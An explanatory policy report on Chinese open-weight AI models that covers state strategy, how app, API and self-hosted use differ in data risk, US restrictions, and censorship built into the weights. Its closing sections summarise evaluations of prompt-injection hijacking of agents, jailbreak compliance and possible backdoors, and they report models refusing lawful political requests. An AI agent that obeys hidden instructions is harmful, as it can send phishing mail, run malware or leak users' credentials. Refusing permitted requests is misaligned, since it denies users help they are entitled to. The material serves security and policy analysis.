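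Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) gives too much weight to one line of Xi's Shanghai speech when it presents the speech as a vow to challenge American dominance with open models. Sheehan (2026) notes in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* that the Chinese government had used very similar language on open source in 2023. Sheehan had expected a stronger endorsement if the leadership were fully committed. The speech's warnings about AI risks were newer. Nine days earlier, Xi had told scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", according to Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that the Shanghai speech contains Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI specifically.

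"Control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control and a preference for domestic technology, so the warning need not be about AI escaping human control. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance openness with security. Supporters and opponents of open release within the government can quote different parts of the speech. Beijing has reportedly already considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

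### Conferences, training and models for developing countries

China uses the annual World AI Conference to present itself as a more generous partner than the United States. At the 2025 conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) based in Shanghai (Geopolitechs, 2025). Representatives of 29 countries, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

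Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, sees WAICO as a rival to Western-led bodies and a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. She notes that China's earlier attempts to set up technology organisations were not very successful, and wants to see a broader range of members before concluding that this one is gaining ground.

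In the Shanghai speech, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years, or about 1,000 a year for the whole developing world. He also promised centres for applying AI with six international groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and said China would help 30 countries use MAZU, its AI weather-warning system. Sheehan thinks the training offer could prove very modest. He suspects that China will do less to carry out its AI promises than it did for the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas infrastructure programme, because government revenue has become scarcer.

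Anyone can download an open-weight Chinese language model, but many countries lack the computers to run a large one, and Chinese companies sell that service. Huawei has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud services in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa. A customer there pays nothing for the weights but depends on Huawei's servers. At the Forum on China–Africa Cooperation, Beijing has also presented shared models and AI infrastructure as a form of joint development.

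Singapore is a wealthier and more independent customer. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore called its work with Alibaba on Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 a milestone in making AI more representative of Southeast Asia. Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that Singapore's choice of Qwen may bring Alibaba's cloud business more customers in neighbouring countries.

Chinese officials and scholars describe open release as a matter of fairness. Xi warned of a "new historical injustice" if poorer countries were left behind, and criticised governments that stretch the idea of national security too far, a clear reference to American chip controls. Jiang (2026), of Fudan University, argues in *解读完善全球人工智能治理体系的重要路径* that AI should be a public resource, not one that a few countries monopolise, and that open source can help. Wang Zhe and Xue Lan, two other Chinese scholars whom Luong cites, argue more practically that open models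 let researchers try more approaches and spread the cost of development.

Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks the appeal to fairness will be more persuasive in countries without leading AI laboratories than in Washington. She also doubts that Beijing would apply its principles consistently. Taiwan is building a language model from its own government data, traditional Chinese characters and minority languages, and it is hard to imagine Beijing supporting that in the name of cultural diversity.

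### State money

The authorities in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have each spent millions on open-source AI, according to Luong. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half, although data centres in those regions were using only 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity. The government also subsidises businesses that pay to use models. Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* (2025) explains that the State Council emphasised state investment and encouraged patient private investors in its AI Plus opinions.

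Most of this support would help a closed developer just as much. Cheap electricity lowers the cost of running any model, and a subsidy for API use may even favour companies that keep their weights private. Meinhardt and colleagues find that the state has mainly helped open-weight developers by creating good conditions, such as a large supply of engineers, and has seldom subsidised them directly. Some local governments have begun to fund projects that work with open-source communities.

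Chinese developers that publish their weights also differ in ownership. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its work. Moonshot's investors include Alibaba and Tencent, and Z.ai's include those two companies and state bodies. Since all three developers publish their weights, state ownership cannot be what separates open developers from closed ones.

### Did companies follow the state?

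By 2023, two years before the AI Plus opinions, Chinese developers had released more open models than closed ones, according to Epoch AI figures that Luong cites. Many of these developers had started with Meta's Llama, so they had an American company's example to follow as well as a Chinese policy.

DeepSeek appears to have succeeded with little or no direct help from the state. Premier Li invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium only after V3 had attracted wide attention among AI researchers. Tom's Hardware reports that government support for AI and chips increased after DeepSeek's rise convinced Beijing that better software could produce results despite American restrictions.

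Baidu is even stronger evidence that companies made their own decisions. The State Council had endorsed open source in 2017, but Baidu kept its main language models closed until competitors had made open ones popular, which suggests that official encouragement was not enough to persuade it.

Still, the state had promoted open-source software for two decades and trained many of the engineers who built the models. It could also stop releases. Webster infers that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. They have reasons to be pleased, since foreign developers now build on Chinese technology and the low prices put pressure on American companies.

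### The "two loops" argument

Luong argues that open models strengthen China through two cycles, one in software and one in factories. In the software cycle, a developer publishes a model, others adapt it, and their work helps developers make better models, which attract more users. DeepSeek's distilled versions of Qwen are one example. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, adapted another Qwen model to describe videos, and in late 2025 its version was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face.

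In the second cycle, a factory adapts a small model for a particular job, collects data as it uses the model, and improves the model with that data, which makes it suitable for more jobs. At one Guangdong factory, AI trained on images from high-definition cameras improved quality inspection, cut equipment repair rates by 20 per cent and saved more than 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year. Because small models can run without the most advanced chips, Luong warns that American export controls could slow the training of large models without affecting this industrial advantage.

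The first cycle clearly exists, though it is not exclusively Chinese, as Cursor's use of Kimi shows. The second is a more doubtful explanation for open release, because a factory that runs its own copy of a model, as BOE can, does not have to share its data with the developer. The Guangdong case shows that a factory can save money, but not that its data improved anyone else's model. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, complained in 2025 that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered".

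Chinese factories could also benefit from models released only inside China, so the second cycle gives developers no reason to release their models worldwide. Luong does not claim that Beijing designed the system from the start, and calls it an open question whether China prefers openness or adopted it out of necessity.

### Is foreign dependence the aim?

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China go further, calling open-weight distribution "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence". They cite the State Council's wish for international influence, and researchers at a state academy who described combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They also argue that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help developers survive heavy losses while undercutting American prices. In their view,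 new licences that require some large companies to negotiate separate terms show that China has begun to collect payment.

The chairmen compare this with Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap equipment spread through American telephone networks before Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody can withdraw downloaded weights, and DoorDash told the committees that it could move most of its uses to other models almost immediately. Dependence is more likely where customers need regular new versions or rent Chinese servers, as Huawei's cloud customers do.

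The evidence of intent is also mixed. The State Council wants influence abroad, and Schaefer agrees with the committees that the popularity of Chinese models gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. But academics may describe a strategy they had no part in setting, and start-ups in many countries accept losses to win customers. Moonshot's revenue limits for Kimi K3 also serve its own commercial interests. Beijing probably recognised the value of foreign dependence after companies had begun to create it, and now has good reason to encourage it.

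## How do the risks of a Chinese app, a Chinese API and downloaded weights differ, and what have governments restricted?

People who use a Chinese developer's app or API send their data to that developer, while those who run the downloaded weights on other machines do not, though they still depend on how the developer trained the model. Governments quickly restricted DeepSeek's app in early 2025 but have done much less about weights. In early December 2026, American companies could still download and use Chinese models, but federal civilian agencies were under orders to remove DeepSeek's models.

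### One message in four set-ups

Suppose a guest writes to a small American hotel chain: "This is Maria Lopez, booking 4471. I'm having surgery on Friday and need to cancel." The chain wants a DeepSeek model to draft the reply.

If a receptionist pastes the message into DeepSeek's app, the text goes to DeepSeek's servers in China, where the company can read it. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes a warning from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that Chinese law gives government cyber and intelligence agencies extensive authority to access private companies' infrastructure. American privacy law still binds the hotel chain, but the chain has no practical way to make DeepSeek delete the message. The app also collects personal details when the receptionist opens an account, and it may fingerprint the phone by recording enough of its settings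 to recognise it again. DHS also cited research that found several critical vulnerabilities in the iPhone version, which criminals with no connection to DeepSeek could exploit.

The chain could instead connect its booking software to DeepSeek's API. Nobody has to install the app, and the software can remove the guest's name and booking number before sending a message, then restore them in the reply. The rest of the message still goes to China. The API may also expose far more data in total than the app, because a receptionist might paste in a few difficult messages a day, while the software sends every message, which could mean 2,000 a day. Using a server outside China only partly reduces the risk. Alibaba also runs Qwen in Singapore, for example, but the Chinese government could still press the company to hand over data stored there.

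DeepSeek can replace or withdraw the model behind its API, as it did with V4-Pro in September. Beijing could also end the service by ordering DeepSeek to stop, or Washington could do so by forbidding Americans to pay for it.

In the third set-up, an American cloud company runs the published weights in an American data centre, so DeepSeek receives no data. The cloud company handles the message under American law and its contract with the chain, and American investigators can demand the data through the courts. In Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), Airbnb says it uses a limited number of Chinese models and runs them only through approved American providers. The cloud company can still switch to a newer version, compress the model to save memory or stop offering it. A customer that uses a router such as OpenRouter also needs to check where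 its requests go, because the router may send them to the developer's own API.

Finally, the chain could run the weights on its own server. No other company would receive the message, and nobody could withdraw the model. But anyone who broke into the server could read every guest's messages, and a small hotel chain probably protects its computers less well than a large cloud company. For many businesses, an American host may therefore be safer.

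| Set-up | Who can read the message | Whose law governs access | Who can change or withdraw the model | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app | DeepSeek, and Chinese authorities on demand | China's | DeepSeek | Loss of text, account details and device data |
| DeepSeek's API in China | The same, for whatever the customer sends | China's | DeepSeek | Constant transfer of customer data; sudden loss of service |
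| Weights at an American cloud company | The cloud company, and American authorities through the courts | America's | The cloud company | Faults in the model |
| Weights on the customer's machine | The customer | The customer's own country's | The customer | Faults in the model; weak local security |

### What remains after the data stays at home

Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, told Reuters that risks remain even when American companies run Chinese models on their own infrastructure. A downloaded model might, for example, censor political topics or contain a backdoor. But a model only produces output, so it cannot contact its developer unless other software lets it.

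If the hotel's program only shows the draft reply to a receptionist, the model cannot send Maria Lopez's message anywhere, but an agent that can open web pages and send emails could. A criminal could also hide instructions in a customer's message that trick the agent into forwarding other guests' details, and this could happen with an American model too. The chain can reduce both dangers by limiting what the agent can do.

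DHS also warned that DeepSeek's models "may contain malware". Weights are numbers, which a computer reads but does not execute, and most developers now publish them in a file format designed to hold only data. However, an older format can run hidden code when a user loads the file, and some models come with programs that the user has to run. The warning is reasonable for those files, but a company can avoid most of the danger by refusing the old format and inspecting the programs.

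### Restrictions on DeepSeek's app in 2025

On 29 January 2025 the security company Wiz reported that it had found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz alerted the company. Nothing suggested that the Chinese state was involved, and a careless American company could have made the same mistake. DeepSeek's users had been relying on its competence as well as its intentions. Companies that ran R1 on their own machines did not send their chats to DeepSeek, so those chats were not in the database.

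Italy's data protection authority had asked DeepSeek the day before what personal data it collected and where it stored that data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data.

South Korea's privacy regulator took a more cooperative approach. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there in mid-February and resumed them in April. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent what users typed to a Beijing company affiliated with ByteDance without asking the users. The foreign, trade and defence ministries also blocked the service on their own computers, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

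Australia and Taiwan focused on protecting official information. In early February, Australia ordered its government departments to remove DeepSeek from their systems and devices, and Taiwan told government agencies not to use it. In the United States, the Navy warned its personnel against DeepSeek and NASA blocked it. The governors of Texas, New York and Virginia restricted state employees' use of DeepSeek, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that also covered other Chinese models, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Virginia's order also barred contractors from using DeepSeek's AI on state equipment and anyone from using it over state wireless networks.

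These actions suited the risk. A privacy regulator can tell a company to change how it handles data, and an employer can keep an app off its phones. None of these actions stopped a private company in Milan or Seoul from running its own copy of R1, and the privacy regulators had little reason to try, because no personal data would have gone to DeepSeek.

### The federal order against DeepSeek

A law passed in December 2025 restricted the use of DeepSeek in intelligence agencies' national security systems. In an order dated 24 July 2026 but not published until October, DHS told civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have. The order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology, so it applies to the weights as well as the app and API. An agency could not keep a support tool based on R1 even if an American supplier ran it in Virginia.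 As The Korea Times notes, private companies and individuals remain free to use DeepSeek.

Most of the reasons DHS gave concern servers in China, data collected from users and flaws in the iPhone app, so they apply only to DeepSeek's own services. Only the brief warning about malware and other vulnerabilities in the models would apply to that tool in Virginia. DHS may have stronger unpublished evidence, but its public reasons do not justify treating the tool and the app alike.

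The order also names only one developer, so an agency could replace DeepSeek with Alibaba's Qwen and still comply. Reuters reported that a federal website was already using an Alibaba model in September to help the public search proposed regulations. Moolenaar wants to close this gap with the No Adversarial AI Act, which he and his colleagues introduced in June 2025 to bar federal agencies from using AI from any foreign adversary, according to *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech* (Baksh and Friedman, 2025). The bill had not passed when he praised the DHS order on 19 October in *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026).

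Agencies have 60 days to request an exception, for example if they need a product for essential work. If DHS counts from 24 July, the deadline passed on 22 September, four weeks before publication. If it counts from publication on 20 October, agencies have until 19 December.

### What the Entity List and export controls can reach

The Commerce Department put Z.ai on its Entity List in January 2025. The list restricts what Americans send to a company, whereas a download brings the company's technology to Americans. Z.ai has published several GLM models since it was listed, and US government testers at CAISI have evaluated one of them. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes an Entity listing as effectively blocking Americans from a Chinese laboratory's technology, but Z.ai's experience suggests that it does not.

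Export controls work better on a closed model, because one company holds the weights. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). It restored them on 1 July. A hotel chain whose support assistant ran on Fable 5 would have lost it overnight, so American services can also be cut off suddenly.

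The Commerce Department could not have done the same to Kimi K3. Moonshot published the weights from China, and American export rules generally exempt technology that anyone can obtain freely. Changing the rules would not recall copies people had already downloaded. Hugging Face could delete the files, but anyone with a one-gigabit connection can download all 1.56 terabytes in about three and a half hours. If 1,000 people had the model and officials found 990 of them, any of the other ten could share it again the same day.

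Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Chips are the clearest example, since just holding K3's weights takes at least 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A hostile group can download the model for free and still struggle to use it on a large scale, though it could manage with a smaller model.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department also announced new limits on selling AI chips to data centres that rent out computing power. The rule covers such data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licences for five additional countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes the aim as restricting remote access to advanced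 American chips and servers. The rule could slow the training of Moonshot's next model, but it doesn't affect the models Moonshot has already published.

### What Washington considered in the summer of 2026

Kimi K3 revived a debate over Chinese models inside the Trump administration in July. Officials discussed regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings, which could discourage companies from using the models even without a ban. The Commerce Department had considered adding several more Chinese laboratories to the Entity List the year before.

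Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the government could sanction Chinese developers if it found that they had stolen intellectual property by distilling American models. Sanctions could restrict more than an Entity List designation, because they usually bar Americans from almost all dealings with a company. They could end payments for Moonshot's API and for the commercial licences that large hosts of Kimi K3 need. It is less clear how they would affect a company that had already downloaded the weights and owed Moonshot nothing.

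Another proposal would have made companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. That would have been a poor way to protect data. The hotel chain's American cloud company might have dropped DeepSeek's model, and the chain might then have switched to DeepSeek's own API, which would still have been legal but would have sent guests' messages to China.

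In August the administration was also preparing a voluntary review of advanced models, from which it planned to exempt cheaper open models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported this in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, the day after the White House met leading technology companies. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* objected that developers should reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish the weights. This principle is sensible for American developers, since officials can ask for changes only before publication. But Moonshot and DeepSeek would have little reason to volunteer for an American review.

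*US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reports that a ban was still under consideration on 28 August, despite protests from Nvidia and others. The administration does not appear to have formally rejected the idea, but Reuters reported in mid-November that officials had "stopped short" of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies. That is accurate for the private market but leaves out the DHS order, which had already settled what civilian agencies could use while officials were still arguing about private companies.

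Congress also considered gentler measures. A bill it advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### The disclosure plan

By November the Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models, according to three people who spoke to Reuters. The aim was to embarrass companies out of using the models without imposing new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

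Disclosure would help people who want to avoid Chinese models, but a short notice could mislead them about the risk. Two hotel chains might both post that they use Qwen, even though one runs it on an American server and the other sends guests' messages to Alibaba. If the notices omit that difference, guests who care about privacy can't tell which chain shares their messages, and the first chain may lose customers even though it gives Alibaba no data.

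A company also cannot disclose that it uses a Chinese model if it does not know. Suppose the hotel chain buys a support tool called FrontDesk from an American supplier, which made the tool by further training Qwen. The chain has dealt only with the supplier, so it may honestly say that it uses no Chinese AI.

### The House committees' proposals of 20 November 2026

The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China tried to address this problem in their joint report. Their investigation covered both API services and open weights, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). In the final report, the chairmen emphasise that weights are hard to trace because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products. They say that finding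 those derivatives is much harder than finding telephone equipment.

They therefore recommend an "AI bill of materials". A bill of materials is a manufacturer's list of parts, and many software companies already keep similar lists so that customers can check whether a program contains a component with a newly discovered flaw. FrontDesk's list might name the version of Qwen it is built on, the supplier that trained it further, and the American cloud company that hosts it. If researchers later found a backdoor in that version, the hotel chain would know within minutes that it had a problem.

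The list depends on suppliers being honest, however, and Cursor did not tell its customers about the Moonshot model inside Composer 2. Officials would need a way to check suppliers' statements, such as comparing a product's weights with published ones, and a supplier could make that difficult by keeping its altered weights private. Even so, a customer or regulator could act on a false entry in a required list, whereas at present a supplier can stay silent.

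The bill of materials is one of 12 recommendations. Smalley reports that the chairmen also want a standard for where companies obtain their models, regular testing of Chinese models and a ban on using them in federal contract work or sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. Other recommendations cover sharing information about threats, penalising illicit distillation, working with allies and building an American alternative.

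The contracting ban could reach further than the DHS order. It could cover a contractor that uses Kimi on its own computers to write a program for an agency, even if the finished program contains no Chinese model. The infrastructure proposal is easier to defend if the government defines "sensitive" narrowly. An electricity company that lets an agent operate its equipment runs a much greater risk than one that uses the same model to summarise manuals. These are proposals from two committee chairmen, and Congress would have to pass legislation to impose most of them on private companies.

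| American measure | Who it covers | Set-ups it reaches | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS order against DeepSeek | Federal civilian agencies | All four | In force |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Federal agencies | All four, for every foreign-adversary developer | Not passed by 19 October |
| Entity listing of Z.ai | Anyone sending it American technology | None directly | In force |
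| Sanctions on developers | Americans dealing with them | App and API, and some commercial licences | Threatened in July |
| Disclosure rule | Companies such as Airbnb | Hosted weights at least | Under discussion in November |
| Bans proposed by House chairmen | Federal contractors and critical infrastructure | All four | Recommended on 20 November |

### Objections from industry and Beijing

Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. The three largest signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs these models, Microsoft rents out servers to run them, and Meta publishes its own.

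A ban would probably hurt start-ups more than large companies. Start-ups would have to pay for a closed American model or rebuild their products around a weaker open one. A large company such as DoorDash can spend months replacing a model, but a start-up may have to stop all other work to do it. The harm would be smaller if the government gave companies time to switch or limited the ban to sensitive work.

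Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies and utilities always ignore security to lower their initial costs. He is right that a company may not pay for all the damage if its systems fail, especially when it supplies electricity or water. This is a good argument for rules on critical infrastructure, but a weaker one for rules on a start-up that uses Kimi to write advertisements.

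Beijing rejects the restrictions on principle. After the DHS order, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Bot Mutiny. The Chinese Embassy told Reuters that politicising technology would stifle AI progress worldwide. China is badly placed to complain, since it blocks ChatGPT and requires companies to register chatbots they offer to the Chinese public.

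The complaint is nevertheless stronger when a government restricts weights than when it restricts an app. Italy and South Korea could point to personal data that DeepSeek was collecting. When an American company runs Qwen on an American server, Alibaba receives no data, so Washington needs evidence of a problem with the model itself.

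## What can a model's weights carry with them?

A company that runs a Chinese model on its own computers keeps its data away from the developer, but it still gets whatever the developer trained into the model. There is strong evidence that this includes political censorship, and good evidence that attackers could easily turn agents built on DeepSeek's 2025 models against their users. One study suggests that DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code when a prompt mentions a politically sensitive group. Nobody appears to have found a deliberate backdoor in a major Chinese release. American models share some of these faults, usually in a milder form.

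### China's rules on generated content

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) explains that Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch.

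*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by the Slovak Asia research institute CEIAS, describes the test required for this approval. The company submits 2,000 questions covering several kinds of risk. Its model must handle at least 90 per cent of them acceptably, either by refusing or by staying within the official line, and may wrongly refuse no more than 5 per cent of the harmless ones. CEIAS thinks companies probably write the harmless questions themselves. If so, a developer whose harmless questions avoid politics can pass with a model that refuses far too many political questions.

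The rules cover services offered to the public in China, and a foreigner who downloads a model's weights is not using such a service. But if a developer publishes the same model it trained for the Chinese market, foreign users get that model's censorship too.

### How censorship enters a model

Some of the political slant in a model's weights can come from its original training text. Chinese censors have removed much of what people wrote about protests, while state media is widespread. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a 2026 Nature study by Waight, Yang and colleagues, found 3.1 million documents resembling state-coordinated media in a public training dataset. These made up 1.64 per cent of its Chinese-language documents, but up to 24 per cent of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions. The researchers then trained Meta's Llama 2 further on just 6,400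 state media documents. When they asked both versions about Chinese politics in Chinese, the further-trained model's answers were more favourable to the government nearly 80 per cent of the time. Any model trained on Chinese web pages may pick up this slant, even if its developer is American.

Developers can also teach a model to refuse questions or give approved answers during post-training. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that tended to trigger censorship in R1 and gave them to DeepSeek-V3, which refused only 13 per cent. Both models were built from the same base model, so R1's extra refusals must have come from later training. The comparison exaggerates the difference, though, because it uses only prompts selected for triggering censorship in R1.

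Finally, a developer can put a filter around its service. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's API returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk" for some of the 646 sensitive topics used to test R1. People who download the weights do not get this filter, so tests through a developer's API can overstate the censorship in the weights.

### Tests of Chinese models

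In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models had repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models. The rates were still fairly low. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

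CAISI then expanded its set of questions and tested Kimi K2 Thinking. In Chinese, the model's answers matched about 26 per cent of the Party's talking points, about the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528. The figure was only 7 per cent in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. Because the questions had changed, these figures do not show that Kimi was more censored than V3.1.

Studies that count refusals find larger differences. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36 per cent of the time and Baichuan 60 per cent, while no American model refused more than 2.8 per cent. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek even refused to give travel advice about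 a section of the Great Wall, perhaps because inscriptions nearby praise Mao.

Chinese and American models differed much less on topics that Beijing allows people to discuss, so weaker technology cannot explain the whole difference. ChatGLM, which came out before the 2023 rules took effect, refused only 10 per cent of the time. This may mean that the rules changed developers' behaviour, but ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate.

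In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked four Chinese and four American models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the city names and the word for the government between requests. Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but refused for Chinese cities.

| Test | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
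| Repeated misleading Party narratives, in Chinese (CAISI) | 12% (DeepSeek V3.1) | 2–3% |
| Refused questions about Chinese politics, in Chinese (Pan and Xu) | 10–60% | 0–2.8% |
| Refused political requests about China, in English (Liu and colleagues) | 86% | 23% |
| Refused the same requests about another country, in English (Liu and colleagues) | 24% | 0% |

The Chinese models were especially likely to refuse requests that would help people organise, even in support of the government. They refused 54 per cent of requests to organise pro-government activity, but only 24 per cent of requests to express a pro-government opinion. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models often avoided helping without openly refusing, for instance by sending the user to official channels. They did this in 23 per cent of Chinese answers and 2 per cent of English ones, so a count of refusals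 understates censorship in Chinese. Liu and colleagues also counted blocks by a service's filter as refusals, and they could not tell how much of the censorship was in the weights.

Censorship can distort answers about other countries too. In April 2026 CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories. On sensitive topics, Kimi K2.5 switched to Chinese Communist Party messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter. Asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi began with Australia and then praised China's peaceful development under the Party. On the ten most affected topics, the four models switched to Party messaging in an average of 24 per cent of answers in English and 59 per cent in Mandarin.

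Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, however, stayed at about 14 per cent in both languages, so developers working under the same rules can produce very different results. CEIAS asked each question only once in each language and tested no American models for comparison. It also used OpenRouter, where the companies hosting a model may add their own instructions.

Most of this hardly matters to a hotel chain that uses Qwen to answer guests in English, but it matters much more to a business that summarises foreign news or serves Chinese-speaking customers.

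### American models on China

American models have this problem too. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from American companies and DeepSeek to write flyers and poems criticising governments. The models refused 34 per cent of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14 per cent of requests about freer countries.

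The average hides large differences between models, which Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five protest flyers requested about Donald Trump and none of the five about Xi Jinping. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, did the same. But Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so this kind of caution is avoidable.

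American models also give more flattering answers about China when they answer in Chinese. Waight and colleagues had people compare commercial models' answers without knowing which language each had come from, and the raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 75 per cent of the time. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found almost no propaganda in English from either R1 or OpenAI's o3-mini-high, with one and two cases in 1,200 answers. Both models produced some in Chinese, and R1 produced about one and a half times as much as o3-mini-high.

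These studies do not show that Beijing pressured American developers. Training text and general caution about local laws could explain the results. Chinese developers face the same influences but must also pass a political test, and that test probably explains much of the difference in the table.

### R1 1776

In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 further trained to remove its censorship. Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes checking the model on more than 1,000 sensitive examples in several languages and reports that the model kept its reasoning ability. R1's weights already contained much information about the subjects it refused to discuss, so Perplexity did not have to teach it Chinese history from scratch.

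In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. It discussed the forbidden topics at full precision, but began refusing some of them again when the researchers stored its weights as 8-bit numbers to save memory. One plausible explanation is that further training had changed the weights so slightly that rounding them undid some of the changes. A company that relies on such a model should test the exact version it runs, especially if a cloud provider has compressed it.

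This version also shows how Chinese censorship can spread to a model that began as an American one. DeepSeek had made the 70-billion-parameter R1 by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and the model learned R1's refusals too. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan, also notes that R1's censorship passes to models distilled from it.

### Hijacked agents and weak safeguards

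An attacker hijacks an agent by getting it to follow instructions hidden in something it reads, such as an email or a file. In 2025 tests, CAISI found that agents based on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model it evaluated, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on leading American models. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details.

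R1-0528 was also easy to misuse. When CAISI added a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training, the model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI gave agents a simulated workspace and hid instructions in emails, calendar events and documents to make the agents carry out four harmful tasks. For each combination of task and hiding place, it used whichever of 31 publicly known attacks worked best on the model. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

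CAISI then used software that kept generating new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. The test covered only one harmful task and one place to hide the attack, but it may be a better guide to real attacks because criminals also adapt. CAISI had earlier found that an American model, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, resisted known attacks well but failed far more often against new ones designed for it.

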